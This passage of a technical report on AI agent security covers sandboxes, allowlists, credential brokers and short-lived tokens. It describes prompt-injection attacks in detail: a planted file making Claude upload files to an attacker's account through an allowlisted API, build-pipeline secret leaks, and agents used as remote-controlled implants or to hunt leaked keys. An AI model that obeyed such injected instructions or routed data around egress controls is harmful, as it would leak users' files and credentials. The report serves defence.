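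After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt on Slack for discussion, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The team then added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files that left through an approved address

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, so Anthropic put the API's address on Cowork's allowlist. In January 2026, days after Cowork launched, the security company PromptArmor showed how to steal files through that address. Willison (2026) called the attack a creative workaround.

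The attack began when the user added a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key to Cowork's folder. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them through Anthropic's file-storage service to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist. The Decoder reported that nobody had to approve any of these steps.

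The user's own credentials stayed in the keychain, but the attacker didn't need them because the planted file supplied a different credential that the API also accepted. Keeping secrets out of a sandbox therefore doesn't protect the other data inside it. Anthropic counts this among the risks it missed. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already described the same use of the file service in Claude's code interpreter, as SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reported.

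Anthropic's fix was a second proxy, inside the VM, that can read the encrypted traffic to the API. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that VM and rejects any other key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, since these could be used to get around the restriction. Anthropic put the proxy inside the VM because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program, and their origin can be determined only inside the VM. A likely drawback of this location is that code that gained administrator rights inside the VM might be able to tamper with the proxy.

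Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations but now calls it a "capability grant", because each entry lets the agent use every function available at that address. Allowing the API for conversations with the model had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. Sites that coding agents use every day have the same problem. A project may need GitHub, a site where developers share code, only to download a library, but anyone with an account can also upload there. Anthropic warns in its documentation that allowing such a broad domain can let data out.

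By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the domain name a program gives when it connects and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. Some hosting networks serve many sites from shared machines, so a program may be able to name an approved site and then reach another one. A company can prevent this with a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but it has to build and maintain that proxy. Destinations that only supply software aren't necessarily safe either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke through a package proxy.

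In Anthropic's experience, the established components (the hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's filters) held, while the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. That experience includes only the failures the company knows about, but it is a reasonable argument for keeping custom code small. An allowlist entry is also safer when it specifies an account and an action as well as an address. Anthropic's fix specified the account.

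### Trust decisions in build pipelines

Many software projects use a build pipeline, a series of automatic jobs that test proposed changes and publish new versions. These jobs often have access to secrets, such as the key for publishing a package. Developers have added agents to these pipelines to answer bug reports and review changes, both of which strangers can usually submit. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the security company Wiz, counts more than 12,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's agent and more than 1,000 that use Google's. Wiz advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls the agent's input will succeed in injecting instructions.

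Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds agents for testing companies' defences, attacked the pipelines of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He used the vendors' own code repositories, with the settings they ship or recommend. The findings appeared in July 2026. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports his explanation that prompt injection delivered the attacks, but the secrets leaked because one part of the harness relied on a safety decision another part had made for a different purpose.

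At Anthropic, the harness approved a command because it appeared only to read information. A later step published the command's output, because publishing was the default. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they let a stranger cause a secret to be read and posted in public. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged found three flaws in succession in a pipeline with 23 security checks, finding each new one after Anthropic had patched the last. His last method wrote nothing and made no connection to a server of his own. It revealed the secrets through a side effect of ordinary requests to an approved public site, another case of an allowed destination being used to leak data.

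Google's Gemini CLI agent removed secrets from the environment it passed to each command, but the command could still read them from the process that started it. OpenSSH's developers had designed their privilege separation to prevent this. Google gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10, and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust.

OpenAI's pipeline ran Codex twice in the same workspace. The first run handled untrusted material and had fewer privileges. An attacker could make it leave instructions in a file, which the second, more privileged run then loaded as trusted. OpenAI separated the runs into isolated jobs, so the second no longer picks up anything the first leaves behind.

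Anthropic had made a related mistake in Claude Code on users' own machines. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which the program processed a project's files before asking users whether they trusted the project. In the clearest case, a settings file in a downloaded project could start a command before the question appeared. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it reads such settings.

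Meged's general remedy is to recheck trust when a program uses a result, instead of relying on an earlier label such as "read-only". This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation. Meged also argues that the three vendors share a faulty assumption about how to build a harness. One tester's work on three products can't show how common the problem is, and his employer sells this kind of testing. But the vendors' responses support the individual findings, since Anthropic paid him for his reports, and Google and OpenAI changed their designs. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws.

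### What isolation hides from the defenders

Companies often install software on employees' computers that monitors running programs for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software couldn't inspect activity inside it. Cowork runs Claude's code in a VM to isolate it from the rest of the computer, and this isolation also blocks the monitoring software, which can detect the VM only as a single process with unreadable contents.

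So far, Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from Cowork afterwards, and it concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Codex can also send records of its approvals and tool results to a company's own systems, but OpenAI leaves this off by default. A team that relies on either product's isolation therefore has to arrange another way to see the activity that the isolation hides.

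Logs may not reveal data theft. Anthropic notes that when injected text causes an agent to send data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore prefers to scan tool outputs before the model reads them, although this slows the agent and still misses some attacks.

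## Keeping the key outside the sandbox: credential brokers (2026)

Sandboxes and allowlists often leave a key where the agent's code can read it, and are meant to keep the key from getting out. In 2026 several companies moved the key out of the sandbox to a credential broker, a service that holds the real key and adds it to requests it approves. Anthropic's git proxy for the web version of Claude Code had already done this for git.

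An experiment with decoy keys gives some idea of the harm a single leaked copy can do. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University put cloud and AI keys inside 300 packaged copies of a web server and published them on public registries. According to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), bots used more than half of the first round's Amazon keys within a minute. The OpenAI keys were little used for weeks, until somebody sent 143 requests with one of them in less than a day and emptied the account. The researchers suspect that thieves resell working keys. The experiment didn't involve AI agents, and a key on a public registry is easier to find than one in a private transcript. Still, an owner who replaces a key after noticing the leak may well be too late.

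### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in her team's code-management service. The service requires a bearer token, which only the broker has. The steps below combine features of several products, and a given broker may lack some of them.

1. The agent's code writes an ordinary web request and puts a placeholder token where the real one belongs. In Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, the placeholder is just the text "proxy-managed", according to Faisal (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*.
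2. The broker works out which session sent the request. A fixed placeholder proves nothing about the sender, so the broker has to rely on something else, such as the connection the request came in on.
3. The broker compares the destination, the method and the path with the session's rules. The method is the kind of operation (GET reads, POST adds, DELETE removes), and the path is the part of the address after the site's name. A rule might allow POST to the comments of issue 745 and nothing else.
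4. If the request passes, the broker fetches the real token and swaps it for the placeholder.
5. The broker opens its own encrypted connection to the service and sends the request.
6. The broker removes any credentials from the reply, because a service may repeat parts of a request in an error message.
7. The broker records the request, its decision and the use of the token, but not the token itself. Then it passes the reply to the agent.

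If an injected instruction makes the agent post its credentials on a public page, the page shows only the placeholder. Because the broker sends the request itself, it handles all traffic between the agent and the service. An attacker who compromised the broker would get that data along with the keys.

### Four ways to attach the key

Step 4 is harder than it looks because most web traffic is encrypted between the program that sends it and the service that receives it. A proxy can normally see which site the program is contacting, but it can't find or replace the placeholder without decrypting the traffic. The operator therefore sets up the sandbox to trust certificates that the broker issues. The broker can then present itself to the agent's code as the service, read the request, and encrypt it again on a second connection to the real service. Programs that accept only the service's own certificate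 won't connect.

One way to attach the key is to configure the agent's tools to send their requests to a proxy outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes such a proxy, which adds credentials for approved destinations. If the tools address the proxy as though it were the service, the proxy doesn't have to intercept an encrypted connection. But each tool needs the right setting, and a program that ignores it will send only the placeholder or no credential at all.

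With injection at the network layer, the sandbox's traffic passes through a firewall or gateway that adds the key on the way out. This doesn't depend on the tools' settings, and existing scripts can work unchanged, but the gateway has to decrypt their traffic. The hosting companies Vercel and Cloudflare offer this for agent sandboxes, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

A connector that the agent calls by name avoids the decryption. The agent asks for an operation such as "add comment" and supplies the text, and a program outside the sandbox builds the request. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools. Somebody has to write a connector for each service, and it doesn't help scripts that call the service directly.

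*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform for running agents that instead gives the secret to the tool. The agent and its MCP tools run in separate containers, each with its own files and processes, and the platform puts a secret only in the container that needs it. This works for a database password as well as a web token, because the tool can use any protocol. But the tool holds the real key, so a flaw in the tool can expose it. Benkovich and Valkov work for the company that makes Agyn, and they compare its features with those of rival platforms but report no attacks on it.

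| Variant | What it needs | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy the agent's tools use | The right setting in each tool; decryption unless tools address the proxy directly | Tools that ignore the setting; protocols other than web requests |
| Injection at the network layer | Control of all the sandbox's traffic; decryption | Programs that accept only the service's own certificate; other protocols |
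| Connector called by name | A connector for each service | Scripts and command-line tools that call a service directly |
| Secret in the tool's container | A separate container for each tool | Flaws in the tool, which holds the key |

A product can have a broker for one key and not for others. In March 2026, NVIDIA's agent sandbox, OpenShell, kept the key for the language model at a gateway but put keys for services such as GitHub in environment variables inside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces least-privilege credential scoping* (2026) presents this as least privilege, since each sandbox gets only the keys its user selects and loses them when the user deletes the sandbox. This limits how many keys an agent can leak, but the agent's code can still read and copy the ones it has.

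### Connections other than web requests

Docker Sandboxes checks web requests at a proxy on the user's machine. Other TCP connections need a rule that names the address and port, and the product blocks UDP and ICMP traffic. The Japanese technology site @IT reports this in *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, citing an August 2026 article by Docker. Docker's article also pointed out a weakness in how the product handles SSH, the remote-login protocol.

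The user's SSH key stays outside the sandbox. Docker gives the sandbox a channel to a helper program that signs logins with the key, so that commands such as "git push" work. Code inside the sandbox can't copy the key, but while it runs it can request signatures and log in with them. Docker relies on the network rules to restrict which servers the code can reach over SSH.

OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that Docker Sandboxes also, for a time, applied its allowlist to web traffic but forwarded lookups for any site name. A program can hide data in the names it looks up, so it could have sent out private files this way. It could not have sent a key that only the proxy held, which is a fair argument for having a broker even when the sandbox leaks.

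### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic released Managed Agents, a hosted service that runs long tasks for customers, as a public beta in April 2026. In an earlier design, the harness, the agent's code and the credentials shared one container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker using prompt injection in that design only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the tokens found there to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

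Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower permissions but objected that this would assume a limit on what Claude could do with a restricted token, and the models keep improving. Instead, it moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a command and getting text back. This also keeps a container crash from ending the whole session.

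A vault holds the credentials for outside services. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses that token to find the right credential in the vault, then calls the service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential, so a break-in at either one wouldn't directly expose it.

*How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent review by hi120ki, found that everyone with API access to a workspace can use every credential stored in its vaults. For example, Bob can start a session with Alice's vault and have the agent read her Notion pages, which Notion itself would not let him see. Anthropic's console warns about this when a user saves a credential. hi120ki recommends letting only administrators use the console, and published a separate interface that connects each user to their own vault. The session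 token identifies the vault to open, but the proxy also needs reliable information about who is behind the session.

hi120ki also points out that the sandbox's network access is nearly unrestricted unless the customer chooses the limited mode, so the agent's code could still send files elsewhere.

### Whether the sandbox can read the Git token

Git works differently in Managed Agents. When the sandbox starts, Anthropic uses a repository's access token to copy the repository, then wires the token "into the local git remote", the saved address that Git contacts to send or fetch changes. Anthropic says the agent can send and fetch changes without handling the token, and that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox where Claude's code runs.

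These statements could describe two arrangements. Git normally saves a remote's address in a plain settings file inside the repository. If that address includes the token, Claude can push changes without handling the token, but any code in the sandbox can read it from the file. If the address instead leads to a proxy that adds the token outside the sandbox, as in the web version of Claude Code, the file doesn't contain the token. Only the second arrangement fits Anthropic's broader claim, but the phrase about wiring in the token sounds more like the first.

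hi120ki describes the token as embedded in the remote and also concludes that code in the sandbox has no way to reach credentials, but reports no test of this. The question therefore remains open on the published evidence. A customer could settle it by inspecting the saved address in a session with a test repository. Until then it would be prudent to assume that the agent's code can read the token, and to use one that opens only that repository.

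### OpenAI's one readable key

Some OpenAI customers run agents in their own environments. The program that connects such an environment to OpenAI needs a key, and OpenAI's guidance warns that code written by the agent can read it. OpenAI therefore made a key that can connect environments but can't authorise anything else in its API. The customer's main application key, which can start sessions and run up charges, stays outside the environment.

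For other companies' services, OpenAI recommends a broker where possible. A secrets manager stores keys in encrypted form, but OpenAI warns that if the customer takes a key out and puts it in the agent's environment, the agent's code can read it.

OpenAI leaves customers to set up this broker, while Anthropic runs the vault and proxy for Managed Agents. Customers who build their own broker can choose stricter rules than a general service would offer, but they also have to find its bugs. The failure of Anthropic's allowlist proxy suggests that finding them is hard even for a company with a security team.

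### CapSeal: permission for one kind of request

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a research prototype of a broker with much finer rules. It is designed to replace possession of a key with permission for a particular kind of action. It uses capabilities in nearly the sense Hardy preferred for his compiler, as tickets for specific objects.

The agent first registers a session with the broker, which runs on the same machine. The operating system identifies the calling process to the broker, so a process can't claim another's identity. The agent then requests a capability and states the intended action, and the broker can grant the request, refuse it or require further approval. If the broker grants the request, the agent gets a handle, a reference to the capability that works only in that session, even if copied.

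Each request made with the handle must include a recent timestamp, a value never used before, and a sequence number higher than the last one. These checks prevent an attacker from resending a valid request they have recorded. The handle also expires and allows only a set number of calls.

CapSeal's capabilities are typed, so web requests and SSH commands have different rules. A capability for a web request can fix the method, site, path and content format. In one example, Jin and colleagues allow only POST requests to a chat service, and the content must match a declared format. The broker rejects requests in which the agent supplies its own login header. That rule would also have helped against the theft from Claude Cowork, where a planted file supplied the attacker's API key.

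For SSH, the broker runs the remote command itself and returns a limited amount of output. The capability specifies the server, the user, the beginning of the command and the number of arguments, and the broker checks the server's key to make sure it has reached the right machine. Jin and colleagues rejected the kind of signing channel that Docker Sandboxes provides because its misuse is hard to limit. As a result, existing tools built around such a channel need changes.

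CapSeal was compared with two systems, B1 and B2, in which the agent had direct access to the secrets. The tests covered web requests and SSH, and used prompts designed to make the agent reveal a key or use it outside its permitted scope.

| Test | B1 and B2 (agent has the secret) | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web API key revealed | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key revealed | 0% | 0% |
| Web key used outside its scope | 0% | 0% |
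| SSH key used outside its scope | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row shows a benefit, and it follows almost directly from the design, since an agent can't reveal a key it never receives. The results for use outside the permitted scope don't show whether CapSeal's rules work, because the unprotected systems didn't misuse their keys either. The 95% confidence interval for those rows is 0 to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials, all with fixed prompts and scripts. A better test would use attacks that succeed against the unprotected systems and measure how many the broker stops.

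CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to write either one. These figures come from tests with servers on the same machine, and they leave out the time to set up an SSH connection. Jin and colleagues exclude attackers who become administrator on that machine, since an administrator can read the broker's memory. Running the broker on a different machine, or at least outside the agent's virtual machine, would keep its memory out of such an attacker's reach.

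### Stopping misuse as well as copying

A hijacked agent can still send the broker any request that the rules allow. In the issue 745 example, it can post a comment that is insulting or contains text from a private file, and the broker will attach the token because the destination, method and path are correct.

As with OpenSSH's host key, an attacker can use the token but still can't copy it. Her access ends when the operator closes the session, and every use goes through the broker, which can count and record it.

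Rules on actions can narrow the remaining access. A rule on request methods and paths can let the agent add comments but not delete the project. Some services receive every operation at one path and name the operation in the request's content, so the broker must check the content too. A format like CapSeal's could permit a comment but reject a field that closes the issue. A limit on the number of calls might stop a hijacked agent after five bad comments instead of letting it post five thousand.

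Managed Agents has rules for each MCP tool. In hi120ki's example, an agent may read Notion pages freely, must ask a human before creating one, and can never delete one. But the vault can't reduce a token's permissions. If it holds a Slack token that can both read channels and write messages, the customer has to restrict that token at Slack.

Even simple rules can fail when the broker and the service interpret an address differently. If a service treats "Admin" and "admin" as the same page but the broker doesn't, a rule that blocks one spelling still allows access through the other. In November 2026, Docker (2026) made its path rules ignore capitalization and warned users to review any rule that had relied on it.

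The broker receives the comment's text without its history, so no rule on the form of a request can detect whether the text came from a private file. CaMeL's tags do carry that history, at least while the data stays inside its interpreter. The two defences would work better together, because a policy in the interpreter could block the comment before it reached the broker, and the broker would still protect the token if the agent's code got around the interpreter.

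### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A broker prevents a key from being copied only if it sends the key to the right place. In November 2026, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs disclosed a flaw in Docker Sandboxes (CVE-2026-136998) that could cause it to send the key to the wrong place.

Developers can add kits, which are packages that set up an agent and its tools, to Docker Sandboxes. When a developer approves a kit, Docker records which domains may receive her keys. On later runs, however, Docker checked only whether she had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and not whether the destination was one of the recorded domains, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. If an update to the kit changed the destination to an attacker's server, the proxy replaced the placeholder with the real key and sent it there without asking her again.

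The agent's code never saw the key, and nothing escaped from the virtual machine. The failure was inside the broker, between approving a destination and attaching the key. Docker kept using an approval after the thing it applied to had changed, a mistake that fits Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks. Comparing the actual destination with the approved list each time the proxy attached a key would have stopped the theft.

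SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the logs didn't show that the proxy had added a key to the request, so the connection looked legitimate. An administrator would have noticed a problem only if they knew the request contained the key.

Version 0.43.0 introduced the faulty code, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November. Keys now go only to destinations that the developer approved for that type of credential, and a kit with no approved destination gets no key. Earlier that month, Docker made a similar change for user-defined secrets, which no longer work without a listed destination. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and PCQuest notes that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Users of the affected versions should still review their approvals and replace a key if they find suspicious activity.

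Other programs that hold keys have had the same kind of flaw. Mend.io's *CVE-2026-44992* (2026) describes how a settings file in a project could make the agent program OpenClaw redirect requests that carried the user's key for the AI company MiniMax. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56259* (2026) reports that an outsider could choose the server to which Crawl4AI, a tool that collects web pages for language models, sent its keys. Like Hardy's compiler, these programs let somebody else choose the target, and anyone who can choose where a request containing a key is sent can take the key.

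A proxy can also leak keys into the sandbox. Daytona (2026), a company that rents out sandboxes, found in April that its proxy passed the caller's login credential into the sandbox along with the request. Code in the sandbox could have used the credential to reach the organisation's other sandboxes, and this would have looked like ordinary activity in the audit logs. Daytona fixed the fault within five hours by making the proxy remove the credential before forwarding the request.

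### One service with every key

The Docker flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google, because they all used the same credential-handling code. One mistake in a broker can therefore expose keys that would otherwise have leaked one at a time. A broker is also a tempting target because the sandbox must be able to contact it. GitLab points out that an agent that takes over any service on its allowlist can use that service's connections. If that service were a broker, the agent would also get its keys.

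Without a broker, the same keys are in many sandboxes, and any script that an agent runs can read them. A defender has to secure every sandbox, and an attacker may use a stolen key within seconds. A broker gives defenders one program to audit and one place to install a fix. Docker fixed the vulnerability for all 13 services with a single release.

The broker looks like the better choice wherever an agent reads text from strangers, because taking over a small proxy should be much harder than persuading a model to print a file. This depends on the broker staying small. CapSeal's broker grants capabilities, holds the keys, enforces the rules and writes the record. Jin and colleagues count combining these roles as a strength because no request can go around the broker, but it also means that one break-in defeats every control. Separating duties, as in Jing's design, would put at least the record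 somewhere the broker can't rewrite it. CapSeal partly addresses the risk of rewriting by making its records tamper-evident, so that later changes leave traces.

Keys can also be spread across components, but a central one tends to remain. In Agyn, each tool has only its own secret, but the program that starts the containers must first collect all of the tools' secrets. An operator can limit how much a single failure exposes by running separate brokers for separate teams and loading only the keys that current sessions need. The Stony Brook experiment suggests that restricting the keys' permissions also helps. Bots found and tested its restricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys, but nobody used one to run a model at the owner's expense. A broker's failure does less damage if its tokens have narrow permissions and expire quickly.

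## Short-lived tokens and separate identities for agents (2025 to 2026)

A broker is meant to stop anyone from copying a key. Another way to limit harm is to issue tokens that give access to very little and expire soon, so that a copy is almost useless.

A token's scope is the set of actions it permits, such as reading issues or adding comments. Its audience is the service it is meant for. A service that checks the audience rejects tokens issued for other services, so a malicious tool that receives a calendar token can't use it to read email. Expiry is the time after which no service should accept the token, and revocation means cancelling it before then.

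Issuers often sign their tokens, which lets a service check a token quickly without contacting the issuer. This makes revocation harder, because the service won't detect that a token has been cancelled unless it checks with the issuer. It relies instead on an earlier decision, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. A short expiry at least limits how old that decision can get.

An issuer can also bind a token to one holder. The token identifies a public key, and the holder must sign each request with the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't produce the signature. If the private key is in a file next to the token, the thief can take both, so the key has to be somewhere the agent's code can't read it. Even then, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to request signatures, as a hijacked OpenSSH child process could.

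### From a user's login to a token for one agent

Since 2020, OAuth has had a standard procedure for exchanging one token for another. Suppose the user from the earlier example again wants her agent to comment on issue 745. Here the broker requests the token, although a harness could also request it.

1. The user logs in to her company's identity service with a password and a second factor. The service issues a login token, which goes to the broker and never enters the sandbox.
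2. When the agent wants to comment, the broker sends the login token to the company's token service, along with a credential that identifies the agent's session. It asks for a token that can add comments in the code-management service.
3. The token service checks that the login is still valid, that the user may comment there, and that the company allows this agent to comment on her behalf.
4. It issues a new token that expires in 15 minutes.
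5. The broker attaches the new token to the agent's request. The code-management service checks the signature, audience, expiry and scope, posts the comment, and records both the user and the agent.
6. If the job takes longer, the broker asks for another token and the token service repeats its checks. If an administrator has blocked the agent in the meantime, the exchange fails.

| | The user's login token | The agent's token |
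|---|---|---|
| Identity | The user | The user, with the agent's session named as the one acting |
| Audience | The token service | The code-management service |
| Scope | Requesting tokens for anything the user may do | Adding comments |
| Lifetime | A working day | 15 minutes |

The new token should never permit more than the user, the company's rules for the agent and the request all allow. If U is what the user may do, A is what the company lets the agent do, and R is what the broker requested, the token's permissions are the overlap of the three:

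permissions = U ∩ A ∩ R

An agent with broad rights gains no rights by working for a junior employee, and an agent working for an administrator doesn't gain administrator rights.

The service still has to offer a scope that narrow. If its narrowest option is "write to this project", the token also lets the agent close issues, so the broker has to block those requests with its rules on request paths.

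### Five minutes from a code search to a key store

ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The operator states a goal, and language-model agents plan and carry out the steps. A GitHub user published it in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). From August, unnamed attackers used it to search GitHub for leaked secrets and log in to companies' Microsoft cloud accounts with the ones that worked.

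Microsoft disclosed the campaign on 5 November. In one intrusion, an agent found an application's client secret in public code and logged in as that application. Five minutes after starting its search, it began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud store for keys and passwords. The security company GitGuardian describes the sequence in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. Some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right version without human help.

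Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five minutes come from one observed case and aren't an average. Other attacks that autumn took longer. In one that Google described, the intruders took 15 minutes to get from a compromised account to deep system access. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, gained privileged access just under three hours after first targeting an organisation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). A security team that reviews alerts once a day would be too late in all three cases.

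A client secret is a long-lived password for a program. Microsoft's login service accepts it and issues the program a temporary token. The temporary tokens didn't help in this case because the attacker had the client secret and could request new ones. Shortening a token's life does little while the secret is in public code.

Microsoft recommends managed identities where a service supports them. The cloud platform authenticates the software running on it, so developers have no client secret to store or leak. On a virtual machine, software usually gets its token from the metadata service, so an operator who switches to managed identities also has to keep the agent's sandbox from reaching that service.

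### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retests old discoveries every year. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports the results for secrets that the company had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026, so fewer than one in ten of the remaining working secrets stopped working during that year. The figures exclude secrets that no longer worked in 2022. The company has an interest in alarming numbers, but testing whether a key works is fairly simple.

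GitGuardian explains that replacing a key is rarely a single step. Teams have copied it into build systems, container images and other repositories, and they leave it alone because they fear breaking something. Agents have also increased the number of leaked keys. Setup guides for MCP tools often show developers how to put a key directly in a configuration file, and GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025. It could confirm that 2,117 of them worked.

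GitGuardian also tested how well an agent finds secrets. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository, some in current files and others in side branches or old versions, and gave the repository to a copy of ARTEX that had no secret scanner. Some prompts asked the agent to look for secrets, and others asked only for a security assessment. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials, and it began looking within 6 to 13 seconds even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. One was an Amazon key that a developer had apparently removed in the next change. Git keeps earlier versions, so deleting a key from the current file leaves it in the repository's history, and the key works until somebody revokes it.

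The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test measures only discovery. According to a commentary in SC Media, however, Google's Gemini got into three real companies during a May 2026 test by the company Irregular, and in two of them it logged in with a working credential from a public repository.

### A 90-day key and a 15-minute token

Suppose a company accidentally publishes a credential the moment it is issued, and an attacker takes five minutes to get from starting a search to starting the theft, as in the Microsoft case.

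| When the search starts | 90-day key | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The theft starts after 5 minutes and can go on for almost 90 days | The theft starts after 5 minutes and can go on for 10 more |
| After 10 minutes | Almost no difference | The token expires as the theft would start |
| After an hour | Almost no difference | The token is useless |
| After 60 days | The attacker has almost 30 days | The token is useless |

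Most credentials leak some time after they are issued. If a leak is equally likely at any moment in a credential's life of L minutes, and the attacker takes d minutes to start using it, the chance that it still works is 1 − d/L. With d = 5, that is two in three for a 15-minute token and 99.996% for a 90-day key. Averaged over all leaks, the attacker can use the credential for (L − d)²/(2L) minutes, which is about 3.3 minutes for the token and 45 days for the key.

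A 15-minute token will often fail to stop an attack as fast as the one Microsoft saw. It helps much more against slower attackers and anyone who finds the token in old code. A token that lasted less than five minutes would stop this attack, but the system would have to exchange tokens more often, and an outage of the token service would halt the agents sooner.

A 15-minute token would have outlasted the main destructive phase of an intrusion by a group Microsoft calls Storm-3168. That phase took about seven minutes and included more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of which succeeded. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that Microsoft saw five tokens issued to the application identity used to do the damage. Although that identity had broad rights, some of the attempts were stopped by resource locks and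 deletion protection, which work regardless of how long a token lasts.

An attacker with brief access can also create credentials that last much longer. In October 2026, Storm-0940 stole credentials belonging to cloud applications from the software company ConnectWise and used them to log in to its customers' systems. In one of these, the security company Huntress saw an application give itself the top administrator role, and the intruders created new secrets that would expire in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Cancelling the original credential wouldn't cancel those secrets. Keys stolen from a key store also keep their own lifetimes, however short-lived the token used to steal them. GitGuardian therefore advises companies that replace an exposed credential to look for keys, accounts and roles created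 with it.

### The dispute over narrow tokens

Anthropic distrusted narrow tokens in Managed Agents because narrowing a token means assuming a limit on what a model can do with it. Suppose an agent has a token that only lets it edit files in one repository. If one of those files is the script that publishes the company's software, the agent can change the script, and the build pipeline will run it with the publishing key. Together, these modest-looking permissions let the agent publish software. The designer would have to foresee every such combination, and a more capable model can find ones the designer missed.

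The application in the ConnectWise attack that made itself an administrator is an extreme case. Permission to assign roles is in effect permission to do anything, so a scope that includes "assign roles" isn't narrow, even if it omits "administrator".

Other defenders point out that isolating a credential doesn't help when an attacker can misuse it without stealing it. GitGuardian cites an incident called GitLost, in which an attacker used prompt injection to misuse an agent's existing access to repositories. The extent of the agent's access determined what the attacker could reach, and a broker alone would not have prevented the incident. In the Storm-3168 case, the deletions relied on roles that let the application manage storage and other resources. An application with a read-only role would have leaked data but deleted nothing.

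Anthropic still limits scope in some cases. Cowork's session tokens have reduced permissions, and Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if it can only read a database than if it can write to a production system. After the ARTEX attacks, Google recommended both least privilege and short-lived credentials. Anthropic's argument against using scope in place of isolation is convincing, but it is a much weaker reason to issue a broad token behind a broker. A broker can also fail, as Docker's did, and a narrow scope then limits the loss.

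### API keys and OAuth logins on Claude's platform

In November 2026, the security company Darktrace published a laboratory test in which researchers took remote control of Claude Code. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*, the test assumed that the attacker had already broken into a developer's machine and taken the Claude credentials stored there. The researchers then sent Claude Code orders and collected the results through memory stores, a feature that lets agents keep notes between sessions.

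Over nine jobs, the agent mapped a simulated company network, found a working account, copied a 1 GB file and uploaded it to Anthropic's file-storage service. All the orders, results and stolen data passed through the address that Claude Code normally contacts to use the model, so an egress allowlist would have let them through.

Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, said that a standard API key gives access to memory stores but an OAuth login does not. The attacker therefore could not have sent orders through the memory stores of a developer who had only logged in through OAuth. The two credentials differ in scope, so an API key with narrower permissions could also have prevented this. OpenAI applies the same principle with a key that can only connect environments.

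The comparison comes from an interview, not from a second run of the experiment with an OAuth login. Bazalgette said an attacker could also hijack an OAuth session, though he thought that would be harder. Darktrace tested only Anthropic's platform, found no vulnerability in it and hasn't seen the method in real attacks.

He recommended OAuth or a similar login where possible, and otherwise short-lived keys with a narrow scope. Against an intruder who stays on the developer's machine, the short life would probably help least, since the intruder could take each new key when it arrived. Storing keys where the machine's ordinary programs can't read them would help more.

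### The agent's own identity or its user's

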